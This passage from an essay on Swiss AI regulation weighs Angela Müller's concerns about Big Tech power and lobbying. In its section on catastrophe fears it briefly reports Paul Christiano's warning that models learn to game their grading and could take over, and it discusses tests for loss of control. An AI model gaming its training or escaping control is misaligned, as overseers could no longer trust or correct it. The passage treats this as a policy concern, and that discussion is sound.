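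Müller agrees with more of this than the public dispute suggests. She too wants technology-neutral rules, a sectoral approach and a check of existing law before new legislation. The main disagreement is about when the law should intervene. In *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, Heimann's interview with her for the news site Watson on 6 June 2026, she called for conditions that AI companies must meet before their products reach the market, and for conditions on organisations that use AI.

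Müller's position is stronger on enforcement than on economic effects. Existing law may well cover a discriminatory hiring program, but that doesn't help an applicant who never learns that one was used. The companies whose practices most need to change are also the least likely to adopt a voluntary code. Suppliers that already meet EU requirements could probably meet similar Swiss ones at little extra cost. But Switzerland is a small market, and stricter conditions might lead some suppliers to delay their products or stay away. Müller's case for going further than the EU would be more convincing with an estimate of that effect.

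### Power, public opinion and lobbying

In her 2026 interviews, Müller talked less about individual gaps in the law and more about the companies behind the systems. She told Heimann that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others were by far the richest companies in the world, and that public authorities, schools, media and individuals could hardly avoid their products. She said private companies had accumulated great power before, but this combination of economic, public and political power was unique. She found it "creepy" given the openly anti-democratic ideologies coming out of Silicon Valley.

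"Unique" is debatable. In 1920s Germany, for example, Alfred Hugenberg controlled a large newspaper and film business, had close ties to heavy industry and led a political party. The dependence she describes looks newer. Hugenberg's readers could buy another paper, but a school that has built its teaching and administration around one company's software cannot easily replace it.

Müller returned to the subject in August at a Zurich conference on AI and law, where the lawyer Martin Steiger interviewed her for a podcast published on 14 September. In *DAT419 KI* (Steiger and Von Gunten), she added the chipmaker Nvidia to her list and said that these companies work closely together and invest in one another. The effect on democracy struck her most. She said people face so much content, much of it synthetic, that they find it harder to notice what is relevant. She argued that a democratic society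 needs reliable information and some shared basis of facts, and that losing that basis gives the companies enormous power over public debate.

The flood of synthetic content and the concentration of the tech industry are overlapping problems. AI has made content cheap to produce, so the flood would continue even if hundreds of small companies supplied the tools. Concentration has more effect on which content people see, because a few companies run the main search engines and social networks. Breaking them up might reduce their influence over debate without reducing the flood. AlgorithmWatch CH's 2023 test of Bing Chat showed that a chatbot could give voters unreliable answers, but it did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion or vote.

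In both interviews Müller rejected the idea that AI is a force of nature. She told Steiger and Von Gunten that it is a product that many people and companies make money from, and that the question is not whether to be for or against it. This usefully corrects claims that regulation is pointless because the technology is coming anyway. But it doesn't follow that Switzerland alone can set terms for companies whose main markets are elsewhere, which is one reason the convention and compatibility with EU law matter to her case.

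Besides regulation, Müller wants more public money for AI research, so that alternatives to Big Tech's products can emerge, as well as support for journalism and for people's ability to take part in democracy. Public funding could reduce dependence on a few suppliers of AI models, but a publicly funded model would probably still need chips from Nvidia or a similar company.

The headline of the Watson interview attributes Switzerland's slow progress to "intensive lobbying". Business groups publicly argued for light rules, and the government chose an approach they liked. That fits Müller's explanation, but the government also had its own reasons, including the amount of legislation that alignment with the AI Act would have required. Proving that lobbying caused the delay would require evidence of changes inside the administration, such as drafts that became weaker after meetings with industry.

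Companies do have access to lawmakers. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that nearly 30 of the 246 members of parliament formed a group on AI in October 2026, supported by the software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI. The group's president, Dominik Blunschy, said that parliament had to understand the technology before deciding on rules for it. The group plans two events a year during parliamentary sessions, as well as visits to companies and institutions. It may influence the coming bill, but it was formed too late to explain a delay that Müller was already criticising in June.

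### Fears of an AI catastrophe

Müller told Steiger and Von Gunten that the concentration of power in a few companies frightens her more than the technology itself, which she finds rather fascinating. Two weeks later she was a guest on another podcast, from the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft. The description of the episode, *NP085 Studiogast Angela Müller, KI und Demokratie, Gesundheitsdossier-Verschlüsselung* (2026), lists what remains of the "KI-Doomsday-Panik" (AI doomsday panic) among the topics. The phrase is the podcast makers' own, and the description doesn't give Müller's answer.

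Some prominent AI researchers would rank her concerns in the opposite order. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, has warned for years of a substantial risk of an AI takeover. The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

If Christiano is right, some of Müller's remedies would not address the main danger. A public laboratory that trained its models in the same way could produce the same problem, and more competition could leave each developer less time for safety work. Conditions that a product must meet before it reaches the market would be more useful, provided they included tests for loss of control and covered powerful models that companies use only internally. The 2024 paper asks providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy but doesn't mention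 either point. Müller's and Christiano's concerns still overlap, because a few companies with little outside supervision currently decide how much risk to take. Müller told Steiger what frightens her more, and didn't argue in that remark that a takeover is unlikely.

Catastrophic risk has also become an issue in Swiss politics because Geneva will host the next international AI summit in June 2027. Members of the National Council from all parliamentary groups have called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories went further, proposing in a motion that the government use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from the most capable systems. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, though it shared some of the concerns behind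 it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).
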